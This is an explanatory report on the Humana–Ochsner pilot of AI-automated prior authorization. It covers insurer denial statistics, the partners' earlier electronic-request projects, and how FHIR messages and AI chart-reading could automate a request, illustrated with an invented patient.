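# The Humana and Ochsner pilot of AI-automated prior authorization

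## What is prior authorization, and why do insurers require it?

In December 2026 the insurer Humana and Ochsner Health, a Louisiana hospital system, announced a pilot that uses artificial intelligence to automate most of the process of requesting an insurer's approval for care. The AI works inside Ochsner's electronic medical record and approval workflow. *Humana, Ochsner partner on AI prior authorization pilot* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that Humana was already talking with other health systems interested in the technology.

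Prior authorization is an insurer's approval of a service, device or drug before a patient receives it, which the insurer requires as a condition of payment. A provider (the physician, practice or hospital that delivers the care and bills for it) risks not being paid if it proceeds without approval. Insurers mostly require prior authorization for expensive care. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US public insurance for older and disabled people, 99% of members need approval for some services, most commonly hospital stays, skilled nursing and chemotherapy, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). The yearly count by KFF, a health policy research organisation, is the best public record of how often insurers deny approval.

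### One request by the manual route

Suppose a physician orders an MRI scan of the spine for a patient with back pain, and people do every step by hand.

The physician orders the scan in the electronic health record, the software that holds the practice's charts. Before anyone books it, a staff member has to find out whether the patient's plan requires approval, which can vary by plan. In a December 2025 survey by the American Medical Association (AMA), the national physicians' organisation, 62% of physicians said this was difficult to determine for medical services (Henry, *Only 1 in 3 doctors trusts insurers’ prior authorization promises*).

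If the scan does need approval, the staff member searches the chart for evidence that the patient meets the insurer's coverage criteria, the written clinical conditions for treating a service as medically necessary. For a spinal scan, these might include several weeks of physiotherapy that did not help. The staff member gathers the visit notes, earlier results and treatment history, and submits them through the insurer's web portal or by fax, phone, e-mail or post. Henry reported that the phone is still the most common method for medical services.

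At the insurer, a nurse usually reads the file first and can approve the request if the file shows that the patient meets the criteria. Otherwise the nurse asks for the missing pages or passes the file to a physician who works for the insurer, and this physician normally issues any denial. The ordering physician may get to argue the case in a peer-to-peer review, which AMA (2026) describes as a discussion with a "peer" from the health plan about why the service is necessary. These calls can interrupt a day of appointments, and in the December 2024 edition of the survey, the AMA found that 65% of physicians had to take part in them at least sometimes.

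The insurer then approves the request, denies it, or approves part of it, for example by allowing 10 therapy sessions when the physician asked for 14. The patient or the provider can appeal a denial, first to the same insurer. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its denial, it must send the case to an independent reviewer, even if the patient doesn't ask.

Federal rules gave Medicare Advantage insurers 14 calendar days to answer a standard request in 2025 and have given them seven since January 2026. The limit for urgent requests is 72 hours. Most answers come much sooner. The median for standard requests in 2025 was about one day, and less than a day at Humana, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). But that measure covers only the time from submission to decision. It leaves out the time an order waits in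 a queue at the practice, the search through the chart, and everything that follows a denial. The median also doesn't show how long the slower requests take, and insurers don't have to publish that.

Physicians' own estimates are the only figures for the work on the provider's side. Physicians told the AMA that they and their staff complete an average of 40 requests per physician per week and spend 13 hours on them, or about 20 minutes per request.

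### Medicare Advantage and the fixed payment

Traditional Medicare pays providers for the services they deliver. Under Medicare Advantage, according to Reuters, the government pays a private insurer a set rate to manage a member's care, and the insurer pays the providers. The rate varies with how sick the member is, but not with how much care the member later uses. Medicare Advantage enrolment rose from 22 million people in 2019 to 33 million in 2024, when, according to KFF, 54% of eligible beneficiaries were enrolled.

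An insurer keeps what it does not spend on care, and bears the loss when care costs more than expected. In the second quarter of 2026, Humana (2026) reported a benefit ratio of 91.2% in its insurance business, meaning it spent about 91 cents of each premium dollar on members' care. The whole company made $952 million before tax on revenue of $40.9 billion, or about 2.3 cents per dollar of revenue. At those rates, a 1% change in the cost of care equals roughly 0.9 cents of each premium dollar, which is well over a third of the company's margin.

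That gives insurers a strong reason to control use, though it is not evidence that any particular denial was wrong. Insurers also have reasons not to restrict care too much, because members can switch plans and untreated illness can cost the insurer more later. Still, prior authorization requests are far more common in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare. KFF counted 1.7 requests per Medicare Advantage member in 2024, against about 0.02 per person in traditional Medicare, which requires approval for only a short list of services.

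### Humana and Ochsner

Humana and UnitedHealth Group are the two largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Humana took in $80.5 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $64.5 billion a year earlier. It has stopped insuring employers' staff, and it lists the concentration of its revenue in Medicare products as a risk for investors. It also runs primary care clinics for older people under the name CenterWell.

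Humana expected its individual Medicare Advantage membership to grow by about 25% in 2026, whereas in November 2025 Reuters had reported that it expected to lose about 425,000 such members. Growth like this is a risk as well as a benefit for an insurer on fixed payments, because new members may need more care than their premiums cover. Parduhn (2026) reports in *Humana expects another year of Medicare Advantage membership growth in 2027* that the number of 2026 sign-ups was a major concern for investors, although executives said the company was now much better placed to absorb further growth.

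Ochsner is a not-for-profit health system based in New Orleans. It also draws patients from beyond Louisiana, and Ochsner Health's *Ochsner opens The Debra H. and Robert J. Patrick Neuroscience Institute* (2026) presents the new centre as one for the whole Gulf South. A contract dispute in autumn 2026 suggests how important Ochsner is in the state. O'Donoghue (2026) wrote in *Medicaid provider might end its coverage for Ochsner network, affecting 70,000* that 70,000 patients could face disrupted care after December 1 if talks failed with a single insurer in Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes.

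### The case for requiring approval

Insurers require prior authorization because physicians and patients choose care but mostly do not pay for it, and providers who bill by the service earn more by doing more. Reviewing care before paying for it can stop treatment that is useless, risky or fraudulent. KFF, which does not advocate for insurers, calls prior authorization one of the primary tools for restraining costs in US health care.

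The best evidence that prior authorization saves money comes from a Medicare test on ambulance rides. In December 2014, Medicare began requiring prior approval in selected states for repeated, scheduled non-emergency rides, to test whether this would save money while maintaining access and quality. The requirement saved about $650 million over four years. After the test met the conditions for expansion, Medicare extended the requirement to the whole country by September 2020.

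Medicare has since applied the same idea to hospital outpatient procedures whose use had risen sharply, starting with ones that are often cosmetic, such as eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin injections. Later additions included implanted spinal stimulators and fusion of the neck vertebrae, where an unnecessary operation exposes the patient to surgical risk as well as costing money. Across all the services on its list, Medicare's reviewers turned down 22.9% of requests in fiscal year 2024, about three times the share in Medicare Advantage. This suggests that reviewers refuse a large share of requests when the review is limited to a few suspect services.

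The ambulance scheme's savings may not carry over to Medicare Advantage. The scheme covered one service that Medicare had reason to suspect and that nobody had previously screened in advance. Medicare Advantage insurers already review a broad range of care and approve more than 90% of requests in full, so they may not save as much on each service. Even narrow programmes draw complaints. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients have called a 2026 trial of AI-assisted approval in traditional Medicare "horrendous", while federal officials defend it as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs.

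### Requests, denials and appeals

Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024, according to KFF. They fully or partly denied 4.1 million of them (7.7%), compared with 6.4% in 2023 and 7.4% in 2022. Patients and providers appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those they appealed.

The last figure covers only denials that were appealed, though people often take it to mean that four out of five denials overall are wrong. Of the 4.1 million denials, about 470,000 were appealed and insurers reversed about 380,000, or roughly 9% of all denials. Nobody contested the other 3.6 million. If all of those were sound, at most 9% of denials were mistakes. If they were as weak as the appealed ones, the share was about 81%. The counts alone don't show whether the true share is near either figure or somewhere in between.

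What would help is knowing why people don't appeal, and here the AMA's December 2024 survey has some answers. Two-thirds of physicians (67%) said that they did not expect to win. To the extent that they judge their own cases correctly, the weak ones drop out and the appealed ones are better than average, so 81% is too high for the rest. But 55% also cited a lack of staff or time, and 53% said that the patient's care could not wait. Neither has much to do with the merits, so there are probably many good requests among the 3.6 million too. (The pessimism is itself a little odd next to an 80% success rate. Physicians may have had other kinds of insurance in mind, where appeals succeed less often.)

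A denial can also be reversed on appeal even if the first reviewer read the file correctly. The original request may have lacked a document that the appeal supplied, though the patient still had to wait. Insurers may review appeals more carefully than initial requests because of the automatic independent review, a possibility that KFF attributes to the federal health department's inspector general.

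Comparing insurers by denial rate requires similar care. The last column below shows denials per member, which is KFF's 2024 figure for requests per member times the share denied.

| Insurer | Requests per member | Share denied | Denials per 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth Group | 1.0 | 12.8% | about 13 |
| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | about 13 |
| Elevance Health | 3.0 | 4.2% | about 13 |
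| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | about 36 |

Humana's denial rate was less than half of UnitedHealth's, but a Humana member was about as likely to have a request denied, because Humana required approval much more often. A low denial rate can mean that an insurer requires prior authorization for a lot of care it will approve anyway.

For 2025, KFF reported that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of appealed denials. The denial rate may have risen from the earlier 7.7%, but the two rates can't be compared directly, mostly because they were averaged differently. The 2025 data cover six large insurers, which had to publish only percentages, so KFF weighted them by membership instead of by number of requests. If two insurers of equal size had UnitedHealth's and Elevance's 2024 figures, weighting by membership would give an average denial rate of 8.5%, while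 pooling their requests would give about 6.4%.

### The case against, as physicians and patients make it

Physicians object mainly that prior authorization delays care, leads patients to abandon treatment, and takes up staff time. Their most cited evidence is the AMA's annual survey. According to West, in *Prior Auth Still Adversely Affecting Physicians Despite Health Insurers’ Pledge*, the latest survey polled 1,000 practising physicians (600 specialists and 400 in primary care) in December 2025. Of these, 95% reported that prior authorization delays care, and 79% that it at least sometimes leads patients to abandon treatment. Two in five have staff who work only on prior authorization. In addition, 26% said that it had led to a serious adverse event for one of their patients, and according to Medical Economics (2026), 20% reported that it had led to a hospitalisation.

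Physicians also dispute that prior authorization saves money overall. In the same AMA survey, 88% said it leads to more use of health care, for instance when patients first have to try a treatment that does not work or when they come back for extra visits.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The AMA campaigns against prior authorization as insurers now practise it, and its survey collects physicians' estimates and perceptions, not records. The question about serious harm asks whether the process has "ever" led to such an event for a patient in the physician's care, so the 26% is the share of physicians who report at least one case in their whole careers. It does not measure how many patients are harmed in a year. The sample probably also leans towards physicians with a grievance, since the AMA limited the previous edition to those who complete requests in a typical week. Physicians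 may also remember bad cases more readily than others. In the survey, 32% said insurers often or always deny their requests, which is hard to reconcile with a 7.7% denial rate in Medicare Advantage, even allowing for the other insurers and the prescription drugs that the survey also covers.

Even so, the complaint has some basis. The answers hardly changed between the 2024 and 2025 editions, and patients, who are not AMA members, report much the same thing. In a July 2025 KFF poll, 24% of insured adults said their insurer had delayed care they needed within the past two years.

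Physicians rate Humana poorly even though it answers requests quickly and rarely denies them. In the AMA survey, 65% rated the burden of its prior authorization as high or extremely high, second only to UnitedHealthcare's 75%. One plausible reason is volume. Humana receives 2.2 requests per Medicare Advantage member, and practices have to prepare every one, including the roughly 94% that Humana approves in full. Volume can't be the whole explanation, though, because UnitedHealth requires fewer than half as many requests per member and physicians rate it worse.

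## What did Humana and Ochsner announce, and what had they tried before?

The trade news site Healthcare Dive reported the pilot on December 4, 2026. Parduhn wrote that it would "largely automate" requests from within Ochsner's own systems. That wording suggests the pilot will automate the provider's work of checking whether a plan requires approval, searching the chart for evidence, and sending the request. It leaves open whether software will also make the decision at Humana. "Largely" implies that people will still handle some requests, but the automated share could be 60% or 95%.

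The accounts consulted do not specify which services and Humana plans the pilot covers, who supplies the AI, which model it runs on, or how many requests it will handle. They also omit what share of requests go through without human involvement, who handles the rest, whether the system can deny a request, when the pilot starts and ends, and how the partners will measure success.

The list of services is probably the most important of these details, because an automation rate means little without it. If the list covers a tenth of all requests, software that handles 90% of the requests on it has automated only 9% of the total. The results of Humana and Ochsner's earlier project have this problem.

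It isn't clear who supplies the technology. Ochsner keeps its charts in Epic, the largest US electronic health record, and Epic has been planning similar AI. Humana has long worked with Cohere Health, a company that automates prior authorization for insurers, and Ochsner uses software from Latent Health for drug requests. The only clue in the reporting is that other health systems are talking to Humana about the technology. That suggests Humana owns it or can at least help others get it, which would fit Cohere a little better than Latent but doesn't rule anyone out.

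### Electronic requests through Epic

Humana and Ochsner set out to automate prior authorization requests in 2021, building on a partnership that Humana and Epic had formed in June 2019. That partnership originally aimed, among other goals, to speed up prior authorization decisions and show physicians the cost of alternative drugs while they prescribe (HIT Consultant, 2019). It started with drug costs and sharing patient data. *Epic-Humana partnership enters new phase focused on prior authorizations*, from MedCity News, reports that Humana and Epic exchanged clinical information on more than half a million Humana members over about 18 months, including diagnoses, screening results and clinical notes. More than 50,000 providers used the tool that shows what a patient's plan pays for a drug.

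Prior authorization was the next phase. Humana and Epic's *Epic and Humana Deliver on Commitment to Enhance Connectivity and Collaboration* refers in its subtitle to the "first health system to automate prior authorizations", but its text says only that Ochsner would be one of the first. Clinicians would order a procedure and handle the approval on the same screen. MedCity News reported that Ochsner planned to begin its pilots in the second quarter of 2021.

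Under the same package, Humana would show Ochsner's clinicians, at the point of care, which of its members were overdue for preventive services or had a history of not taking their medication. For 2021, the companies also planned to steer referrals towards specialists in Humana's network, which lowers costs.

Epic's *Providers and Health Plans Connect to Fast Track Prior Authorization* (2022) reports that Ochsner and Humana completed 53% of prior authorizations "instantly and automatically" through the project. The figure almost certainly doesn't cover everything Ochsner sent to Humana, because an undated Epic brochure for the same product gives the same 53% for an unnamed partner of Humana and limits it to "in-scope services". Neither document gives the number of requests or the number of services in scope, so the share of all Humana requests completed instantly could have been anywhere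 from a few percent to about half.

Two years later, Ochsner reported a similar result. In AMA's *How to speed up your prior authorization process using electronic health records* (2024), Philip Oravetz, the system's chief population health officer, said that about half of the requests in the subset Ochsner had defined in its early pilots were approved instantly. He was describing Ochsner's exchange with insurers in general and did not name Humana, so his figure is not a repeat measurement of the earlier one. Still, if the software had been steadily learning to handle harder requests, the figure would probably have been higher by then. Ochsner might instead have held the rate steady while adding more difficult services, but Zarefsky (2024), in *With the EHR, half of prior authorizations get instant approval*, described the expansion of the procedure list as still to come.

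Oravetz said that requests that did not get instant approval were also answered faster, in hours to days instead of days to weeks. Ochsner's staff no longer logged in to insurers' websites, and if an insurer needed more evidence, they could send it straight from the chart. Oravetz named missing clinical documentation as the leading reason for denials. He said that giving insurers more data was leading to fewer denials, though he gave no figures.

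He put the staff time saved so far at "hundreds of hours" and expected thousands. The AMA survey estimates that prior authorization takes one physician and their staff 13 hours a week, or roughly 650 hours a year. After about three years, then, the whole health system had saved roughly one physician's yearly burden, or perhaps a little more. The AMA estimate also covers all insurers and includes drugs. Even with a generous correction for that, the saving is small for an organisation of Ochsner's size, because half of a short list is not many requests.

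A later project at Ochsner gives a better idea of the time saved per request. Ochsner's main hospital in New Orleans worked with Epic and another insurer, Louisiana Blue, to receive approval letters electronically, so staff no longer had to fetch them from a portal or scan them in. According to KLAS Research's *Improving Turnaround Times Through Integrated Prior Authorization Workflows* (2026), this saved 317 hours across 2,781 requests and allowed instant decisions in most cases. That is about seven minutes per request, or a third of the 20 minutes that physicians report for the manual route. Much of the remaining time is presumably spent finding the evidence, which electronic letter delivery doesn't speed up.

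### Cohere at the insurer and Latent in the pharmacy

In January 2021, while Ochsner was preparing its Epic pilot, Humana began a separate programme with Cohere, starting with musculoskeletal care (treatment of bones, muscles, ligaments, tendons and nerves). According to Becker's Hospital Review's *New Humana partnership aims to improve preauthorization in 12 states*, about 2 million members and more than 3,500 physicians had access. The 12 states did not include Louisiana. The software let Humana authorize a whole episode of care, from diagnosis through treatment, instead of making the physician ask again at each step.

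Humana extended the programme to all 50 states in 2022, to heart care and surgery in 2023, and to diagnostic imaging and sleep services in 2024, according to Radiology Business. The programme should therefore have covered Ochsner's musculoskeletal requests to Humana from 2022. HealthLeaders reported that Cohere's AI platform also makes suggestions to providers before they submit a request, which is meant to lower denial rates.

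At first, providers could not send requests to Cohere directly from the patient's record. In April 2024 Cohere Health announced a connection to Epic's Payer Platform, which carries data between Epic's customers and insurers, so that providers could submit requests without leaving Epic. Cohere's chief medical officer, Brian Covino, called starting requests from the record the "last mile" towards full automation. On paper, Humana already had most of the parts of a largely automated process in 2024, with AI to review requests and a channel from Epic to deliver them. But a person at the provider still had to make sure that each request contained the right evidence.

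Ochsner, meanwhile, was a design partner of Latent, helping the company develop AI tools for prior authorization of specialty, infusion and retail pharmacy drugs. After 18 months, the two decided to extend the software across the whole health system. Ochsner reported that Latent had cut review times to four to five minutes, "75% faster than industry benchmarks". If that means a quarter of the usual time, the benchmark is 16 to 20 minutes, close to the AMA's figure.

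The saving in total staff time was probably smaller. According to Latent, 20,177 Ochsner patients got faster access to medication in 2024, and each full-time employee handled 96% more requests per month. That means each request took about half as much staff time as before, not a quarter. The two figures can both be right because one compares Ochsner with the industry and the other compares it with its own past, and because reviewing a request is only part of the job. But the 96% is closer to what a hospital would want to know. Both figures come from organisations with a stake in the product, and both measure speed, not whether the software picked the right evidence.

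It's also unclear how much of this applies to the Humana pilot. A drug request often depends on a diagnosis, a few test results and the drugs the patient has already tried. A request for spinal surgery or a stay in a rehabilitation hospital may depend on a physician's description of how the patient is coping, which is harder to check against a rule.

### Humana's promises and its published figures

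In July 2025, soon after insurers jointly pledged to simplify prior authorization, Humana announced that it would remove about a third of its prior authorization requirements for outpatient services by January 1, 2026. It would also answer at least 95% of complete electronic requests within one business day, publish its results, and create a national gold card programme. A gold card exempts a provider from some requirements if the insurer has nearly always approved that provider's past requests.

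Humana says it has met the target for speed, answering at least 95% of complete electronic requests within one business day since January 2026. Its earlier figure was more than 85% for outpatient procedures. The two figures cover different sets of requests, so the improvement may be larger or smaller than ten points.

The 95% covers only complete electronic requests. It excludes the slow ones, which are made by phone or stall because a document is missing. Physicians in the AMA survey still named the phone as their most common method for medical services. If the pilot finds the evidence in the chart and sends it electronically, more requests would be of the kind that Humana already answers quickly, and patients could wait less even if Humana's own review did not speed up.

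The best available baseline for judging the pilot's results is Humana's 2024 denial rate of 5.8% in Medicare Advantage, though that figure covers members nationwide, not Ochsner's patients specifically. Humana also publishes 2025 figures for its Louisiana Medicaid plan, which cover medical items and services but not drugs. These figures are from Ochsner's region, but most Medicaid members are younger than Medicare members and need different care, so the figures would be the right comparison only if the pilot includes Medicaid requests.

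Humana approved the other 94% of requests in full. In the 2021 project, about 53% of the requests on the list were approved instantly. If Humana's usual approval rate applied to that list too, about 41 of every 100 requests were approved only after someone had done more work on them. Software could in principle approve all of those immediately without changing who gets care. A high rate of automatic approval doesn't prove that the software is clever, because the decisions of a program that approved everything without reading it would match those of Humana's reviewers 94% of the time.

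Humana presumably dropped requirements for services that it nearly always approved, which would raise the denial rate among the remaining requests. If the cuts removed a third of all requests, and Humana would have approved every one of them, the denial rate would rise from 5.8% to 8.7% with no additional denials. The real effect is probably smaller, since the cuts apply only to outpatient services. Any comparison of the pilot's denials with the 2024 rate would have to allow for this effect. A better comparison would be with requests that Humana received from similar hospitals in the same months.

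### The year before the pilot

Humana and Epic added more connections in November 2025, when they switched on tools that exchange insurance cards digitally and find a patient's coverage automatically, according to Humana's *Less Paperwork, More Connected Care*. More than 800,000 of Humana's Medicare Advantage members, at about 120 health systems, could use them at check-in. Providers need to know which plan a patient has before they can request prior authorization, though the tools play no part in determining medical necessity.

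In May 2026 CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, listed Ochsner and Epic as early adopters in a new phase of its programme to modernise health technology (CMS, 2026). They joined a group of insurers that included Humana, so the announcement named all the likely participants in the pilot.

Hughes (2026) reported in *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* that in August 2026 Ochsner also became the first health system to use an Epic tool for outpatient visits that uses AI to pull insights from patients' records. The same month, Ochsner was one of four health systems to start using Epic's instant requirement checks, which tell a clinician at the time of the order whether the patient's insurer requires approval. Until then, Epic wrote, health systems had to keep their own lists of insurers' requirements, which caused delays when the lists went out of date. So the first step of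 the process had still depended on these lists, even after five years of electronic requests.

UnitedHealthcare, Aetna and Network Health, a Wisconsin insurer, went live, but Humana did not. Another 16 insurers were testing the checks, and Humana may well have been one of them, since federal rules require Medicare Advantage insurers to support such connections by January 1, 2027. The pilot became public four weeks before that deadline, and Humana would have had to build part of the infrastructure anyway.

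The August checks determined only whether approval was necessary. According to Axios' *Insurer reviews get an automation boost* (2026), the technology did not yet gather the documentation that insurers want or submit it to them, but Epic and the insurers were working on those steps next. In Fierce Healthcare's *Four health systems, including Ochsner and Denver Health, go live*, Ryan Bohochik, Epic's vice president of value-based care, said AI would run in the provider's system, interpret what the insurer asks for, and "scour the record to see if all those requirements have been met". He told Axios he expected human review to remain for the toughest cases.

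Epic, whose software holds Ochsner's charts, gave this description of its plans less than four months before the pilot became public. It is the closest published account of what the pilot seems to do, though it does not describe the pilot itself.

Humana's other large project of 2026 is with athenahealth, which supplies electronic health records to medical practices. The companies had worked together on prior authorization since at least 2024, when athenahealth (2024) announced an industry award for a joint project with Humana, the data network Availity and a family practice. In November 2026 they extended their prior authorization service across athenahealth's network of more than 180,000 clinicians. It checks whether approval is needed, brings Humana's documentation checklist into the record, fills in what it can from the chart, and returns Humana's answer to the same screen.

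Pennic (2026) reported in *Humana and athenahealth Expand Nationwide FHIR-Based Electronic Prior Authorization Across 180,000 Clinicians* that more than 6,000 providers processed nearly 35,000 transactions with Humana in September. Over 70% of these needed no further documents and no work by practice staff. This rate comes from everyday use and is well above the Ochsner project's 53%.

But the two rates may not measure the same thing. A "transaction" could include a check showing that no approval was necessary, which any software could complete easily. "Completed" also doesn't necessarily mean approved. The 6,000 providers were only about 3% of the network and averaged six transactions each in the month, so it's too early to tell how the service performs for practices that adopt it later or use it heavily.

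Despite these doubts, the 70% is a useful baseline for the Ochsner pilot. The steps Pennic describes rely on standard data connections and forms filled in automatically from the chart. If those alone can complete 70% of transactions, AI is worth adding at Ochsner only if it completes a larger share of comparable requests or as large a share of harder ones. Ochsner's requests are probably harder, because a hospital system submits more requests for surgery and inpatient care than a family practice does.

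### What is new compared with 2021

The 2026 pilot repeats much of the 2021 plan. The insurer and health system are the same, the work again takes place inside the electronic health record, and the companies also used the word "automate" to describe the earlier plan.

The clearest difference is the AI. The accounts of the 2021 project describe software that passes requests, answers and documents between Epic and Humana, and none of them mentions AI. As late as May 2024, Oravetz told the AMA that Ochsner was "pretty early on in AI", but he expected it to affect prior authorization "in a very big way" within two to three years. The pilot arrived after two years and seven months. (His other forecast did less well. He thought that electronic exchange of this kind would be standard care within 6 to 12 months, and more than two years later Axios found health systems still relying largely on their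 own lists.)

The AI most likely adds the ability to read the chart. The 2021 connections could deliver a visit note to Humana, but someone at Ochsner had to know which note to send. Software that can find the line showing that a patient finished six weeks of physiotherapy would remove the step that the earlier projects left to staff. This is an inference from Epic's plans and from where the AI is placed in the pilot.

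The scope may also be wider. "Largely automate the preapproval request process" sounds like more than instant approval for half of a select list. But Epic's 53% also sounded broader than it was, because it covered only "in-scope services." The pilot would be a big step beyond anything the two have reported before if "largely" refers to most of the requests that Ochsner sends to Humana, but the gain over 2021 could be modest if it refers to most of the requests on another short list.

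Other health systems are interested enough to talk with Humana, but nothing in the reporting suggests that any has signed up. It is also unclear whether they could repeat Ochsner's results. Oravetz argued in 2024 that Ochsner's work was easy to copy because it ran on a standard platform, and Bohochik said in August 2026 that the new checks were available to any group that uses Epic. But Bohochik also said that Epic had needed to do "a heck of a lot of work" with providers to change how they operate. Ochsner has been making those changes with Humana since 2021, so a hospital that still faxes its requests would have much more left to change.

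## How can a prior authorization request be automated?

Insurers and software suppliers have agreed on standard messages for exchanging prior authorization requests. These messages carry questions and answers between the health record and the insurer, but they can't interpret the chart, so AI reads the parts that need interpretation. The pilot's design may differ from this general one.

Mrs. Landry, an invented patient, is 68 and lost 50 kilograms after weight-loss surgery two years ago. A fold of loose skin hangs over her lower abdomen, and the rash underneath it keeps coming back. Her surgeon wants to remove the fold, an operation billed under code 15830. Humana requires approval for it in at least some plans. Humana's *Virginia Prior Authorization and Notification List* (2026), which covers plans for people with both Medicare and Medicaid, includes the code under abdominoplasty. Humana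 has reason to check, since many people want a similar operation for their looks.

The coverage criteria in this example are invented too:

- The fold hangs at least as low as the pubic bone.
- A rash under the fold has persisted despite at least three months of treatment.
- The patient's weight has been stable for six months.
- If the patient had weight-loss surgery, it took place at least 18 months ago.

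### The messages between the chart and the insurer

The messages use FHIR, a standard format and set of web interfaces for exchanging health data. HL7, the standards body behind FHIR, runs the Da Vinci project, in which insurers, providers and software suppliers write guides to using FHIR. Three of the guides cover the main steps of prior authorization: Coverage Requirements Discovery (CRD) is for checking whether approval is needed, Documentation Templates and Rules (DTR) for collecting the evidence, and Prior Authorization Support (PAS) for sending the request and receiving the answer. Humana already uses all three with athenahealth, according to Pennic, so it has a working version of the insurer's side of the exchange.

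CRD starts when the surgeon signs the order. The health record sends the order to the insurer's server, along with the patient's details and coverage. Under HL7's *Da Vinci* (2026) guide to CRD, the reply can indicate whether the plan pays for the service, whether it requires approval, and which documents the insurer wants. Because the surgeon may be waiting at the screen, HL7 requires insurers to answer most of these calls within five seconds at least 90% of the time. The record then writes the answer onto the order, so nobody has to retype it.

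The insurer's server can also look up past test results or procedures in the patient's chart, using a temporary access key sent by the health record. HL7 recommends that the key expire within 30 seconds. If the server finds enough information to approve the order, it can return an approval number immediately, and nobody has to submit a request. HL7 gives the example of an order for breast imaging that comes back marked "covered" and "satisfied", with an approval number and the billing codes it applies to. This kind of approval is fully touchless, and it can run on coded data and fixed rules without AI.

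Mrs. Landry's order doesn't get that far, because her chart has no coded field for how low the fold hangs or whether a rash persisted. The server replies that it needs documentation, and DTR begins. According to HL7's *Da Vinci* guide to DTR, the health record downloads a questionnaire from the insurer and small programs that search the chart for answers. One program might collect every weight from the past six months, and another the date of the weight-loss surgery. If a program finds nothing, it leaves the answer blank for a person to fill in. The form also hides questions that don't apply, such as the date of weight-loss surgery for a patient who never had it.

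Insurers can send the whole form at once, or send a few questions at a time and choose the next ones based on the previous answers. Sending the whole form reveals the logic behind it. If the insurer sends a few questions at a time, the rules stay on its computers, which HL7 suggests may suit insurers that license their criteria from another company and don't want to disclose them. But then the provider's staff, or its AI, can't work out in advance what the insurer will ask.

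HL7's *Da Vinci Prior Authorization Support (PAS) FHIR IG* (2026) then bundles the order, the completed form and any attachments into a request. It is meant to replace faxes and insurers' web portals, where staff retype what is already in the chart. HL7 wants the answer on the provider's screen within 15 seconds. The insurer can approve all or part of the request, deny it, or mark it "pended", which means the decision will come later, usually after human review. The format can carry an automatic denial as easily as an automatic approval, so any safeguard against automatic denials has to come from the insurer's own rules or the law.

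The two sides often use a converter between them because federal rules require these requests to be in X12, an older electronic format. Few health record systems ever supported it. HL7 cites a 2022 industry survey in which only about 28% of prior authorization transactions were fully electronic in that format. Since February 2024, federal officials have not enforced the X12 requirement for organisations that use the new FHIR interface, so the two sides can drop the converter.

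### How far the messages get without AI

According to HL7, the most automated insurers think they could answer up to 80% of requests in real time. This estimate doesn't specify which services it covers, and the answers could include denials. HL7 also writes that the "overwhelming majority" of real-time responses are currently "pended", largely because the insurer needs more documentation.

Whether a request can get an instant answer depends mostly on the kind of evidence it needs. A provider can attest to a fact, usually by ticking a box. The chart may hold the fact as coded data, such as a lab result or the date of a procedure. Or the fact may appear only in free text or images, such as progress notes, therapy notes and reports. HL7 expects attestation and coded data to allow many more instant answers, but it expects insurers to mark most requests that depend on free text as pending.

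Two of Mrs. Landry's four conditions depend on her weights and the date of her surgery, which are coded data. The surgeon can attest to how low the fold hangs, if Humana accepts that, and HL7 advises insurers to accept attestation wherever it meets their needs. The fourth condition concerns her rash. Her medication list shows that a doctor prescribed an antifungal cream, but only the visit notes record that she used it for three months and that the rash persisted. Without AI, her request would have to wait for a nurse at the insurer instead of being answered in 15 seconds, because one sentence of the evidence is in a note.

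Humana could let the surgeon attest to the rash as well, which would solve the problem without AI. But an insurer that suspects a service is overused is unlikely to accept a ticked box, because it gives the insurer little to check. AI can instead point to the sentence in the note that documents the rash.

HL7's guide also limits how "touchless" the process can be once a form is involved. Software may fill in every answer on a standard form, but a person has to mark the form complete. With a question-by-question form, the insurer's server determines when the form is complete, but if the form leads directly to an approval, the last question has to ask the user whether to issue the approval number. Following the guide strictly therefore requires at least one click from the provider's staff. However, the guide is still a trial standard, and two partners running a pilot could presumably agree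 to skip the click.

### Turning criteria into a tree

Before software can check a chart against written criteria, someone has to turn the criteria into a structured set of conditions, usually a tree. The rule at the top of Mrs. Landry's tree is that all four conditions must hold. Three are single questions. The fourth splits in two, because it holds if she has never had weight-loss surgery or had it at least 18 months ago.

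Each question at the bottom of the tree gets the answer yes, no or unknown, and simple rules combine the answers. If all conditions must hold, the result is yes when every answer is yes and no when at least one answer is no. If any one condition is enough, the result is yes when at least one answer is yes and no when every answer is no. In all other cases, the result is unknown.

The software can answer "unknown" as well as yes or no because a gap in the chart isn't evidence that something didn't happen. If the chart doesn't mention treatment for a rash, the patient may have been treated elsewhere. HL7 also warns designers of these forms that privacy restrictions may hide data. With only yes and no, the software would have to count each gap as a condition met or not met, and either choice would sometimes be wrong.

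A language model can draft the tree from the insurer's policy document, but a clinician should check the draft, because a mistake in it affects everyone who needs that operation, whereas a misread note affects one patient. The policy's wording also leaves choices that a human reviewer would make case by case, such as whether a rash that clears up and comes back has "persisted", or how many kilograms a "stable" weight can vary by. Whoever builds the tree has to make these choices, which become the insurer's coverage policy for automated requests even if nobody thought of them as policy decisions.

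### Finding the evidence

The AI first has to collect the documents that might matter, including visit notes, letters from other clinics, and scanned faxes. Scanned pages need text recognition unless the language model can read images directly. For each condition, the model then looks for relevant passages and returns an answer, the passage, and the document and date it came from.

For Mrs. Landry's rash, the model might find a note from May recording that the rash was still there after four months of antifungal cream. Other sentences in the chart could mislead a simple text search. "No rash today" contains the word "rash", and "Will try antifungal cream" mentions a treatment she hasn't started yet. Clinicians also often copy text from one visit note to the next, so a sentence dated May may describe her condition in January. A good model avoids most of these mistakes, but it needs to read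 the notes together and compare their dates.

The pointer to the source lets a nurse check an answer in seconds, without searching the chart again. Software can also confirm that the quoted passage appears in the note, which catches invented quotations but not misread ones. DTR records whether each answer came from the insurer's data, the health record, or a person, but it has no separate category for AI. Humana could not tell from the label alone whether an answer came from a lab result or from a language model's reading of a letter, so Humana and Ochsner would need to agree on a way to mark the difference.

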